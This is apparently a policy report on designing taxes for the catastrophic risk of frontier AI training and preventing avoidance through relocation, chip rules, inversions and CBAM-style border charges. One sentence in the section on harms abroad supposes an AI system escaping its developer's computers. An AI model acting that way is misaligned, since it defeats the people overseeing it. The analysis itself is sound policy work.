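Whether a risk tax would reach these levels depends on how dangerous the training is. For a developer that makes one run a year, the $50 million tax in the example of four training runs is about a tenth of the lowest break-even tax in the table, so the developer would lose money by moving. If the chance of disaster were ten times as high, the tax would be $500 million, and renting abroad would start to be worthwhile.

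### What Virginia's tax can show

Virginia's electricity tax is the closest thing to a real test, but it is too small to be a good one. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax would cost the cluster in the example at most about $140 million a year, including tax on the electricity for cooling and other overheads. That is less than 2 per cent of the cluster's yearly hardware cost, well below the 7 per cent at which renting elsewhere would save money.

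Data centres also have a strong reason to stay in Virginia, which exempts their equipment from sales tax. The exemption saved them $928.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to state auditors cited by Holland & Knight (2026). That is more than the $600 million a year that the new tax can raise. A company that left would lose this saving unless its new location offered a similar tax break.

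The revenue cap and expiry date on Virginia's data centre electricity tax suggest that the state never meant to discourage construction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*. The tax does close one way of avoiding it, because it also applies to qualifying electricity that data centres generate themselves, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026).

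No published study seems to have measured how companies have responded to Virginia's tax. The tax took effect only in July 2026, and a large data centre takes about two years to build, so the first signs would appear in plans for new sites. If Virginia kept its share of these, that would suggest only that companies tolerate a small, temporary tax. If projects went to Ohio instead, that would show that they can move between American states, which is much easier than moving abroad. Many of Virginia's data centres also do ordinary cloud work, and their operators may respond to a tax differently from a frontier developer.

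The sales-tax exemption has existed for longer and offers slightly better evidence. The auditors estimated that each dollar of tax the state gave up brought in about 48 cents of other state revenue, which implies that the exemption attracted some business but didn't pay for itself. The estimate doesn't show how many data centres would have gone elsewhere without the exemption.

### Who controls the supply of chips

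A developer can't train a frontier model in a country that can't get the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can control chips more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, because chips are physical objects and a few companies dominate key steps in making them.

Each of these steps gives some government a way to restrict where large clusters are built. The United States has authority over the leading chip designers, Taiwan over TSMC's factories, and the Netherlands over ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. South Korea has authority over Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the three big makers of high-bandwidth memory, because they are based there.

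US export controls have the widest reach because Washington claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so a Malaysian company that buys Nvidia chips from a Taiwanese factory can need an American licence. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have used this authority almost everywhere. As CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains, the rule would have determined who could import advanced chips, how many, where they could use them and how they had to secure them. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

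China is the main place where a developer might find chips outside this system, but it makes few of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI also describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

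In principle, a taxing country could refuse to send chips to places that attracted untaxed training, but only if it controlled an important part of the supply chain. Doing so would also be risky. When the United States widened its export controls in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and the two sides then agreed a one-year truce. Tan also warns that burdensome rules could lead data centres in Southeast Asia to buy Chinese chips instead.

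### Who can still buy or rent advanced chips

American export rules changed twice in 2026. The first change came in January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, opened the way for H200 sales to China with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the rule, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if it scores below 21,000 on the government's measure of processing performance and its memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second.

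The exporter must meet the sales cap, protect American supply, and have an independent laboratory in the United States test each shipment. The buyer must check who uses the chips remotely. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that President Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on some imports of similar chips. Because the tests are done in the United States, chips from Taiwan could incur the duty on their way to China.

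Even after the January rule, officials normally refuse Chinese companies' applications for chips for data centres outside China. Those companies could legally rent computing power instead. The second change, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricted such renting from 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

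"Significant" means more than 12 million points on the same performance measure, added up across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 570 chips at January's performance limit would reach that threshold. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had been using about 2,300 of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, more than four times the threshold. Tan considers even 2,300 Blackwell chips far too few to train a new frontier model, so the rule covers much more than frontier training.

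The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction.

| Company | Buying advanced chips | Renting them abroad |
|---|---|---|
| American, operating in one of the five countries | No licence, but the supplier must report | No new restriction |
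| From elsewhere except China and other embargoed countries, operating in one of the five | Licence needed | No new restriction |
| Chinese, operating in China | H200 class case by case, more powerful chips normally refused | Data centre needs a licence above the threshold |
| Chinese, operating outside China | Normally refused | Data centre needs a licence above the threshold |

These rules would do little to stop an American developer from moving its training to Malaysia to avoid an American tax, but they might discourage it from moving its headquarters, since it would then lose the exemption. They mainly affect Chinese rivals, who would find it harder to expand abroad when a tax slowed American developers. The reports on chips sent to the five countries could also help a tax authority see where American companies were building.

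Chinese companies may still be able to rent computing power in the United States. Tan wrote in May that this was legal and that the Commerce Department had little power to prevent it, and the November rule is aimed at data centres overseas. But a Chinese developer that trained in the United States would have to pay an American tax on training.

### How many chips get through anyway

Large numbers of chips reach China despite export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled there through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. At the top of the range, more than half of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

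Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

An American developer can take its chips abroad legally, so it doesn't need to smuggle them. Smuggling matters more for how far Chinese developers could expand in response to a tax. The median estimate of smuggled chips is equivalent to more than three times the chips in Colossus when it was the world's largest AI cluster, though smugglers spread them among many buyers.

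## Taxing where AI is trained, where it is used or where its developer is based

Moving a training run abroad avoids Home's tax only if the tax depends on where the training happens. Home could instead tax AI services where customers use them, or tax its own developers wherever they train. Either choice reduces the benefit of moving training abroad, but leaves developers other ways to avoid the tax.

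### Who pays under each tax

The possible taxes differ in what connects a developer to Home:

- An origin-based tax applies where a developer trains or runs AI. Virginia's electricity tax is one, because it covers data centres in the state whoever owns them.
- A destination-based tax applies where customers use the AI service, as value-added tax (VAT) usually does.
- A residence-based tax applies to developers based in Home and covers what they do everywhere.
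- A territorial tax also applies to developers based in Home, but covers only what they do there.

| Case | Origin-based | Destination-based | Residence-based | Territorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home developer trains in Home | Pays | Pays on sales in Home | Pays | Pays |
| Home developer trains in Foreign | Pays nothing | Pays on sales in Home | Pays | Pays nothing |
| Foreign developer trains in Foreign and sells in Home | Pays nothing | Pays on sales in Home | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
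| Foreign developer trains in Foreign and never sells in Home | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Move that avoids the tax | Train in Foreign | Stop selling in Home | Move the headquarters | Train in Foreign |

Origin-based and territorial taxes give the same results in these four cases. They differ when a Foreign developer trains in Home, because only the origin-based tax covers that training. Countries with territorial corporate taxes usually close this gap by also taxing the local branches of foreign companies.

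None of the taxes applies to a Foreign developer that trains and sells only in Foreign. An origin-based or residence-based tax can help such a developer, because it raises the costs of competitors from Home in Foreign's market. A destination-based tax does not, because it does not tax sales in Foreign.

### When the harm happens somewhere else

A destination-based tax suits harms that happen where customers use a service, but an AI catastrophe need not happen there. A terrorist in Foreign could make a pathogen that spreads to Home, using a model that nobody in Home has bought. A system could also escape from its developer's computers before it is sold to anyone.

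Like a token tax, a destination-based tax misses models that a developer uses only internally. A developer might keep its most capable model for its own research and sell a weaker one. The tax would then apply to the weaker model and reach the stronger one only indirectly, if the research led to something the developer sold in Home.

Even when a developer does sell its model, the tax discourages training only to the extent that the developer depends on customers in Home. To illustrate, suppose that each of the four training runs in the earlier example costs $100 million and that the runs earn $200 million, $170 million, $140 million and $110 million. The gains are the same as before, at $100 million, $70 million, $40 million and $10 million, and each run still causes $50 million of expected harm. All four developers now train in Foreign and sell part of their services in Home.

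Home could charge each developer part of the $50 million, in proportion to Home's share of the developer's sales. Or it could charge the full $50 million to any developer that sells in Home at all. The developer can pay, leave Home's market or cancel the run.

| Home's share of sales | Charge per run | Developers that pay | Developers that leave Home's market but still train | Runs cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
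| 40% | $20m | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | $50m | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10% | $5m | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | $50m | 0 | 3 | 1 |

With 40 per cent of sales in Home, the full charge stops exactly the two runs that do more harm than good. The proportional charge stops only one, because a developer that pays $20 million still makes money from the run worth $40 million.

When Home accounts for 10 per cent of sales, the proportional charge doesn't stop any training runs. The full charge drives three developers out of Home's market, but they keep training models for customers elsewhere. The fourth cancels its run only because it would lose $1 million without its customers in Home. Home can't collect more from a developer than the developer earns by selling there, so a small country can't use this tax to make developers pay in full for a large risk.

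A destination-based tax still removes one cause of leakage. A developer owes the same amount on its sales in Home wherever it trained the model, so moving the training doesn't reduce its tax. Like a border charge, the tax also treats foreign and domestic developers equally when they sell in Home.

A tax on AI use in Home could also make some foreign training safer if developers that took better precautions paid a lower rate. It is also better targeted at misuse by people in Home, such as criminals who use an AI service for hacking.

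### Whether the location of the servers matters

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, examines how much different taxes on AI depend on where the servers are. The paper simulates 2,000 households in an economy that buys its AI from a foreign owner, as Britain might from an American company. The owner charges well above cost, and the excess, or economic rent, leaves the country as licence fees worth about 13 per cent of national output.

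In the simulation, a 10 per cent levy on the value of AI used in the country raised revenue equal to about 3.7 per cent of output, and a 30 per cent tax on the licence fees leaving the country raised about 3.9 per cent. Neither amount changed when Wossnig reduced the share of the AI servers located in the country from 100 to 20 per cent.

As Wossnig acknowledges, this result follows from the definition of the levy, which applies to value used in the country regardless of where the servers are. A tax on computing would lose revenue if servers moved abroad, because it taxes the servers. The simulation doesn't include such a tax, however, so it is better read as a check on the logic than as evidence of how developers would behave.

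Developers' accounting choices are a greater threat to the levy than relocation. In Wossnig's model, letting the AI owner record more of its income in a low-tax country cut revenue from the full set of taxes from about 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output, a loss of 30 per cent. A developer could similarly avoid a destination-based risk tax, for example by selling AI together with untaxed software and attributing most of the price to the software.

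Wossnig argues that the United States should worry more about relocation than countries that import AI should, because taxing American developers could push their activity abroad. That is true of a tax on developers or their computing, but a US tax on AI used by American customers would apply wherever the servers were, just as a British tax on AI used by British customers would. Its disadvantage is that American developers would pay nothing on their foreign sales.

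The simulation covers government revenue and who owns the economy's capital, but does not measure danger. In one version, the AI owner responds to taxes by deploying less capability, and national output falls to about 78 per cent of its untaxed level. Wossnig counts this as a cost. A government worried about catastrophic risk might welcome some of the reduction in deployment, but the model doesn't show whether the owner would also train less.

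The amounts are also illustrative, because Wossnig chose the size of the rent instead of estimating it. Wossnig notes that the leading AI developers were still losing money. The model also leaves out the global minimum tax, retaliation by the United States, and tax treaties, which usually cap taxes on licence fees far below 30 per cent.

### What taxes on digital services can offer

Governments already tax services that foreign companies supply over the internet. *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an IMF working paper by Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), compares the main methods. The last column of the table applies this comparison to AI risk.

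| Method | What it taxes | Main weakness | Value for an AI risk tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT on imported services | Consumption in the customer's country | Does not tax the foreign supplier's income | Shows how to find customers and collect from foreign suppliers |
| Digital services tax | Large companies' revenue from certain digital services | Ignores profit, and customers may bear the cost | Reaches foreign developers, but only through their sales |
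| Wider definition of a taxable presence | Profit of foreign companies that sell without a local office | Often leaves little profit to tax | Collects little from developers that make losses |
| Withholding tax | Payments that leave the country | Needs a local payer, and treaties often limit it | Misses services that people in Home use for free |
| Limits on tax deductions | Payments to related companies abroad | Can penalise genuine business costs | Protects profit taxes, with little effect on training |

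Hebous and colleagues conclude that countries should rely more on broad destination-based taxes, and consider VAT the least distorting method. Their goal is to tax consumption and profit sensibly, so their conclusion doesn't settle how to tax a danger that arises during training. But it does suggest that a destination-based AI tax would be practical. More than 60 countries already require foreign suppliers of online services or low-value goods to register and collect VAT, even if they have no office there.

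However, VAT is a poor model for deciding who should bear a risk tax. A manufacturer that pays $1,000 of VAT on an AI service can normally deduct that amount from the VAT it owes on its own sales, so the tax does not make the service more expensive for it. A risk tax should stay in the price that businesses pay, because an AI system is no less dangerous when its customers are companies.

Companies pass digital services taxes on to their customers through higher prices. According to a French government assessment that Hebous and colleagues cite, consumers would bear about 55 per cent of France's tax, businesses that used the platforms about 40 per cent, and the large internet companies 5 per cent. Google adds a 5 per cent surcharge to advertisements in Austria, equal to the tax rate there. Hebous and colleagues also found that countries imported fewer digital services relative to other services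 after adopting such taxes, which is consistent with higher prices.

They regard this as a failure because the taxes were meant to fall on the companies' profits. A risk tax, however, would work partly by raising prices. Higher prices would directly reduce the use of AI in Home, but they would reduce training only indirectly, through the developer's lost sales.

Britain's digital services tax shows that a government can collect such a tax from very few companies. It applies only to groups with at least £500 million of worldwide revenue from the taxed services and more than £25 million from British users. Eighteen groups paid it for the 2020–21 tax year, and five of them paid about 90 per cent of the total. An AI tax would also fall on a handful of developers, but a revenue threshold would be a mistake, because a developer can train a dangerous model before it has many customers.

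A destination-based tax also has to define use. Suppose a Foreign company pays a Foreign developer for access to a model and offers people in Home a free app built on it. No payment leaves Home, so a withholding tax collects nothing. Digital services taxes address a similar problem in advertising by using the location of the people who see an advertisement instead of the advertiser's location. An AI tax could likewise be based on where the app's users are, if the app company told the developer.

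### Taxing Home's developers wherever they train

A residence-based tax deals with relocation more directly. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt cluster, a tax equal to 20 per cent of hardware costs led developers to build their next data centres abroad. If Home instead taxed developers based there, wherever they built, they would have no tax reason to prefer Foreign.

The tax would have to cover training by subsidiaries. A subsidiary is legally a separate company, so if the tax covered only the parent's own training, the parent could avoid it by setting up a subsidiary in Foreign to do the training. Home could prevent this by taxing the parent on training by every company it controls. Countries already do something similar with profits. The United States, for example, taxes its companies on some of the income of foreign companies they control.

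A Home developer could avoid a tax based on control by taking a 49 per cent stake in a Foreign company that trained the model, or by paying an independent company to train it and then licensing the result. Home could respond by also taxing training that a developer commissions or mainly finances. The more such arrangements the tax covered, the more information about foreign companies Home would need.

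A developer could also change its tax residence. The United States treats a company as American if it is incorporated there, so moving the chief executive to Singapore would not change its residence. Some countries, including Britain, also treat a company as resident if its top managers run it from there.

Companies have used corporate inversions to escape American tax residence. In an inversion, the company becomes a subsidiary of a new foreign parent, often by merging with a smaller foreign firm, while most of its staff and operations stay where they are. Burger King did this in 2014 when it merged with Tim Hortons, a Canadian chain, and the combined company based itself in Canada.

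American law now makes inversions difficult. Under rules from 2004, the United States still taxes the new parent as an American company if the old company's shareholders own at least 80 per cent of it, unless the group has substantial business in the new country. To get below 80 per cent, a developer worth $1 trillion would have to merge with a foreign company worth more than $250 billion, and few are that large. Milder penalties apply if the old shareholders own between 60 and 80 per cent. In 2016 Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger with Ireland-based Allergan after the US Treasury tightened its rules.

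An AI risk tax could use the same test, but the test wouldn't cover a company incorporated abroad from the start or a developer that sold itself to a much larger foreign company.

Exit taxes also discourage developers from moving. Since 2020, EU law has required member states to tax a company that moves its residence or assets out of the country on any rise in the assets' value, even if it has not sold them. Suppose a developer's assets have gained $100 billion and Home taxes the gain at 20 per cent when the developer leaves. The developer pays $20 billion in exit tax, so if leaving saves it $2 billion a year in risk tax, it needs ten years to break even.

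A start-up whose assets had gained only $1 billion would pay $200 million in exit tax, so founders who expected a large risk tax later would have a reason to leave early. Exit taxes also require the government to value trained models and unfinished research, which rarely have a market price.

The global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021, targets a different kind of avoidance. It sets a minimum rate of 15 per cent on the profits of multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a foreign subsidiary pays only 5 per cent, the parent's country can collect the other 10. Since January 2026, groups with American parents have been exempt from the main rules for collecting this difference across borders, though a country can still apply the minimum to profits these groups earn there.

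The minimum tax would do little to stop a developer from avoiding an AI risk tax, because it applies to profits, not to computing. A developer could move to a country with a 15 per cent profit tax and no risk tax without owing anything extra, and a developer that made losses would usually owe no minimum tax anyway. The minimum tax's method of collecting what subsidiaries have avoided elsewhere is more useful. If several countries agreed to apply it to risk taxes, a developer would save nothing by moving its headquarters from one of them to another.

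Under a purely residence-based tax, a developer could use an inversion to move its legal residence abroad, keep training in the same data centre in Home and pay nothing. Adding an origin-based tax would prevent this, because the developer would have to move its training as well as its legal residence to escape both taxes.

### President Trump's proposal of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, President Trump said that American companies would face a "tremendous tax" if they built data centres in other countries. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he wanted to maintain the American lead over China in AI and keep data centres and their jobs at home. *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* (Rainey, 2026) reports that he also believes the most advanced AI must remain in American hands.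 He did not present the tax as a way to make AI safer.

Trump gave no details of the proposal and said he had not yet told his officials about it. The power to impose federal taxes belongs to Congress (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*), and Trump didn't say whether he would seek its approval or try to penalise companies using existing executive powers. Democrats had just won control of Congress in the midterm elections (ABC News, 2026, *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers*).

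The White House repeated the remarks in a summary of the briefing, but none of its releases that day set out a policy, according to *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026). No bill, executive order or draft rule appears to have followed by early December.

It is also unclear which sites the tax would cover. Trump's one example was a planned data centre in Finland. He did not name the company, but Google had announced a €13 billion investment there in September. Deutscher (2026), in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*, observes that many foreign sites run by cloud providers contain AI chips but also do ordinary computing. The Axios journalist Ina Fried notes in Bragg's article that companies often need such sites to give customers quick and reliable service or to obey laws that require local data processing. Much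 of the tax could therefore apply to services for foreign customers that have little to do with frontier training.

Trump's proposal is the reverse of a territorial tax, because it would tax what American companies do abroad but not what they do at home. On its own, it would encourage developers to build data centres in the United States but give them no reason to train less or to train more safely. They might also avoid the tax by renting from foreign-owned data centres, since Trump spoke only of companies that build.

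However, a tax on American developers' foreign training could stop them from lowering their tax bills by moving training abroad if it were combined with an origin-based risk tax. The two rates would have to match. If the rate on foreign training were lower, some developers would still move their training, and if it were higher, they would have a tax reason to train in the United States even where a foreign site was equally safe and cheaper to run.

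A destination-based charge could then cover foreign developers that train abroad and sell to American customers. If all these taxes applied in full, a developer that trained and sold in the United States would pay twice for the same danger, once on its training and again on its sales. The government could avoid this by taxing each training run only once and applying the sales charge only to models whose training it had not taxed.

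## How a border charge on AI services and compute would be calculated

To charge for a model trained abroad, Home has to calculate the tax the training would have incurred in Home, and how much of that tax to assign to the services its own customers buy. The EU does something similar for steel and cement in its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), the most developed border charge on carbon, and some of its methods would suit AI. The main difficulty is dividing the tax among customers, because a single training run produces a model that can serve customers everywhere, whereas each tonne of steel has its own emissions.

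### How the EU charges for imported carbon

CBAM covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*. It has applied in full since January 2026. The importer makes the declaration, not the foreign factory. For most of these goods, companies that import less than 50 tonnes a year owe nothing. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956 establishing a carbon border adjustment mechanism*, an importer that passes the threshold owes the charge on everything covered that it imported that year. The basic calculation is:

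charge = tonnes imported × emissions per tonne × EU carbon price

If a company imports 1,000 tonnes of steel, each tonne emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide when it was made, and the carbon price is €80 per tonne, the charge is €160,000. The charge is lower while EU producers still receive some free permits. Importers can also deduct carbon prices paid abroad, under rules described in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026).

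Importers pay with certificates, whose price follows the EU's permit auctions. The system is running, but nobody has bought a certificate yet. ICAP's *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead* explains that certificates for 2026 imports go on sale in February 2027 and importers must hand them in by 30 September.

Importers can use either the factory's actual emissions per tonne, which an independent verifier must check, or a default value that the EU sets for each product and country (HSF Kramer's *Operationalisation and simplification of the EU CBAM*). Most default values carry a mark-up of 10 per cent in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027 and 30 per cent from 2028. In the example, a default of 2 tonnes would become 2.6 from 2028 and the bill would rise to €208,000. The mark-up gives cleaner factories a reason to report their real emissions.

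Verification has a fixed cost, so it isn't worthwhile for every exporter. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, estimates that using default values may be cheaper than verification for Chinese exporters that send less than 550 tonnes of flat steel a year to the EU.

### Dividing one training run among many sales

For AI, the developer would be a better declarant than the importer, because the importers could be millions of individual customers. Foreign suppliers of online services already register for VAT in many countries. Making the developer responsible would also stop it from avoiding the charge by selling through many small resellers that each stayed below a threshold.

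Suppose a developer trains a model in Foreign, and Home would have charged a $200 million levy for training it there instead. The model earns $10 billion over its lifetime, 20 per cent of it in Home. A proportional charge spreads the levy over all sales, which gives a rate of 2 cents per dollar. Home applies that rate to its $2 billion of sales and collects $40 million, so the developer still saves $160 million by training abroad. The table compares this with other designs.

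| Design | Tax if trained in Home | Tax if trained in Foreign | Saving from training abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No border charge | $200m | $0 | $200m |
| Proportional charge | $200m | $40m | $160m |
| Flat rate of 2.5% on sales in Home | $200m | $50m | $150m |
| Whole levy as a condition of selling in Home | $200m | $200m | $0 |
| Proportional charge with export refund | $40m | $40m | $0 |

A steelmaker that moves abroad also stops paying for emissions from the steel it sells there. But if it lost EU customers who bought a fifth of its output, it could produce a fifth less and emit about a fifth less. An AI developer that lost its customers in Home would still need the whole training run to serve the rest. A proportional charge therefore divides the danger by market, even though the developer has to decide on the training run as a whole.

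The proportional charge also depends on future sales. If Home expects lifetime sales of $10 billion but they reach only $5 billion, a 2 per cent charge on Home's fifth of those sales collects $20 million instead of $40 million. Developers would have a reason to overstate their forecasts, so Home would need to correct the bill later.

Allocating the levy by tokens instead of revenue wouldn't solve this, and would also let a developer lower Home's share by giving away large amounts of usage in Foreign. If Home accounted for 20 per cent of revenue but only 5 per cent of tokens, the charge would fall to $10 million.

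### Charging the whole levy

Home could instead require developers to pay the full $200 million before they sell there. As in the example of the four training runs, this works only if Home's market is worth more to the developer than the charge. If running the model costs half of sales revenue, Home's market is worth $1 billion to this developer, so it would pay. At this profit margin, a country must account for just over 4 per cent of the developer's sales to collect the full levy.

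If five countries, each with 20 per cent of the developer's sales, all demanded the whole levy, the developer would pay $1 billion for training that caused $200 million of expected harm. To avoid this overcharge, each country would have to credit what the developer had paid the others.

Home could reduce these problems by collecting the levy in instalments, for example 10 per cent of the developer's sales in Home until it had paid $200 million, which would happen when those sales reached $2 billion. The tax authority would not need to forecast sales or know what the developer earned elsewhere. A developer with few customers in Home could stay without a huge initial bill, although it might never pay the full levy. Customers in Home would probably pay higher prices, because the instalments add to the cost of each sale.

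### When a default rate lets dangerous developers off

A flat rate would be simple to collect but would not reflect differences in danger. Suppose Home charges 2.5 per cent on three foreign developers that each make a fifth of their sales there.

| Developer | Levy on its training | Lifetime sales | Proportional charge | Charge at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer above | $200m | $10bn | $40m | $50m |
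| A more careful one | $50m | $10bn | $10m | $50m |
| One with fewer customers | $200m | $2bn | $40m | $10m |

If developers could choose between the flat rate and their actual figures, as EU importers can, the first two would submit their figures and the developer with fewer customers would pay the flat rate. It would owe $10 million instead of $40 million, and a 30 per cent mark-up would raise that only to $13 million.

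The EU based its mark-ups on how much its own factories differ from their average, according to the official reasoning reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. AI developers could differ from one another much more than steelworks do, so Home would have to set the default near the top of the plausible range. In this example, the developer with fewer customers would have a reason to submit its figures only if the default exceeded 10 per cent of sales. A rate that high might also drive out developers that were safe but could not prove it.

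Actual figures allow a different kind of avoidance, called resource shuffling. *Border Carbon Adjustments* (Burton, Windorf and Ye, 2026) gives the example of a company that exports aluminium made with hydropower to countries with a border charge and sells aluminium made with fossil fuels elsewhere. Neder estimates that Chinese exporters would owe about €1.4 billion a year by 2034 if their goods had average emissions, but only €303 million if they sent their lowest-carbon products to the EU.

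An AI developer could similarly sell a small, lightly taxed model in Home and its most dangerous one elsewhere. Home could prevent this by basing the charge on all the developer's training, not just the training of the models it sells in Home. Home would then need rules to stop the developer from putting its riskiest model in a separate company.

### Models built from other models

Many models are adaptations of earlier ones. Developers can fine-tune a model by training it further on a narrower set of data, or distil it by training a smaller model on its answers. Developers could avoid almost all of the border charge if it counted only the final stage of training.

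Suppose a developer trains the $200 million model in Foreign, never sells it in Home, and distils it into a smaller model whose own training would incur a levy of $1 million. If 20 per cent of the smaller model's sales are in Home, a proportional charge on its own training collects $200,000.

The EU faces the same problem when a factory makes a covered product from other covered products. It counts the emissions from those inputs, and importers can combine actual figures for some inputs with default values for others, as the National Law Review explains. For AI, Home could add the two levies together and spread them over the sales of both models. If the original earns $6 billion and the distilled version $4 billion, the combined levy is about 2 per cent of sales, and Home would charge about $16 million on the distilled version's $800 million of sales there. Charging each derived model for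 all of the original training would be too much, because with ten such models Home would collect the levy on the same run ten times.

If Home had already taxed the original training, only the later training should count. The calculation is harder when a company distils someone else's model without permission, because the company may not know how much compute the original used and has a reason to deny having copied anything. Home would need default values for well-known models and a way of recognising models derived from them. People may also download an open-weight model for free, which leaves no sale to charge.

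### Foreign AI inside other products

A border charge on a material can encourage companies to import finished goods instead. If imported steel becomes more expensive but imported machinery does not, a manufacturer gains by making the machinery abroad. On 1 December 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to extend CBAM to 417 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium, starting in 2028. The EU Council and Parliament must still formally adopt the deal (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026).

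EU negotiators chose products for which carbon makes up at least 5 per cent of the cost, imports supply at least 10 per cent of the EU market, and production emits at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide (EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026)). Few products that contain AI would pass a similar cost test. If a $100 software subscription includes $10 of foreign AI and the proportional charge is 2 per cent, the AI levy is 20 cents, or 0.2 per cent of the price. Even for a product made entirely of AI, the levy would be 2 per cent, still below the 5 per cent threshold.

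These small amounts could still add up. If $1 billion of the developer's foreign sales went into products that people in Home later bought, Home would fail to collect $20 million, half as much as it collected on direct sales. It could recover much of this from software by charging the model's developer according to where the software's users are. For a car that a foreign manufacturer designed with AI, tracing the AI would probably cost more than the charge would raise.

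### Rented computing and checks on foreign training

A company in Home that rents a foreign data centre for training is easier to charge. The company buys all the computing used in the run, so Home can charge it the full levy without dividing it among later customers. If the company rents 100,000 chips for 100 days, it uses 240 million chip-hours, and a $200 million levy comes to about 83 cents per chip-hour. The tax authority could start from the rental invoice.

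The company could respond by having a foreign subsidiary rent the chips and license the finished model back to it. Home would then be charging for an imported AI service again, with all the problems of dividing the levy. Taxing the parent for its subsidiaries' training, as a residence-based tax does, would prevent this.

Home would also need to check what developers told it. Under CBAM, verifiers visit foreign factories, but the EU acknowledges in its reasoning for the mark-ups that good data on individual plants abroad are difficult to confirm. According to Europalov's summary, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to demand more evidence when an importer's figures looked unreliable, and to fall back on country values in such cases. An inspector can usually watch a steelworks operate, but a training run may have ended months before anyone in Home buys the model, so the inspector would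 depend mostly on records, such as chip purchases, electricity bills and logs of the run.

These records can at least set an upper limit on the compute. Suppose each of the 100,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed. Over 100 days they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer that declared only 10²⁶ would have to explain what the chips were doing for the rest of the time.

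Measuring danger is harder, because electricity bills do not show how well a developer guarded its model or tested it for dangerous abilities. A foreign government might also refuse to admit inspectors. Home could then apply a high default charge, but only to developers that wanted to sell in Home.

Verification is expensive for a steel factory that exports a few hundred tonnes, but for AI it would cost little compared with a levy of $200 million. There are also only a few frontier developers to inspect.

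### Whether to refund the tax on exports

EU producers pay the carbon price wherever they sell, and CBAM gives them no refund on exports. In 2021 the Commission estimated that exporters would lose 6.8 per cent of their market share without a remedy, according to EUROMETAL's *EU's carbon border levy struggles to adjust to exports*. Industry groups made a rebate their central demand, but the Commission did not adopt one (IEEP's *Is the EU CBAM drifting off the climate policy track* (2026)). ICAP reports that in July 2026 the Commission instead proposed giving back some of the free permits that producers are losing and phasing out the rest more slowly, by 2038.

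*Export Carbon Leakage* (Montrone, Wehrl and Scholz, 2026), written for the German Environment Agency, compares four remedies: cash rebates on exports, extra free permits for exporters, a slower phase-out of free permits, and funding for cleaner factories. The first three protect exporters sooner but tend to weaken the incentive to cut emissions unless they come with strict conditions. Funding cleaner factories preserves that incentive but costs more and takes longer to protect exporters.

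An export refund would weaken an AI risk tax even more. In the $200 million example, a developer that trained in Home would get back $160 million because 80 per cent of its customers are abroad. It would no longer save tax by moving, but it would pay only $40 million for training that causes $200 million of expected harm. Any run worth more than $40 million to its developer would go ahead. If Home also treated computing power rented to foreign customers as an export, a Foreign developer could train in Home's data centres and get all its tax back.

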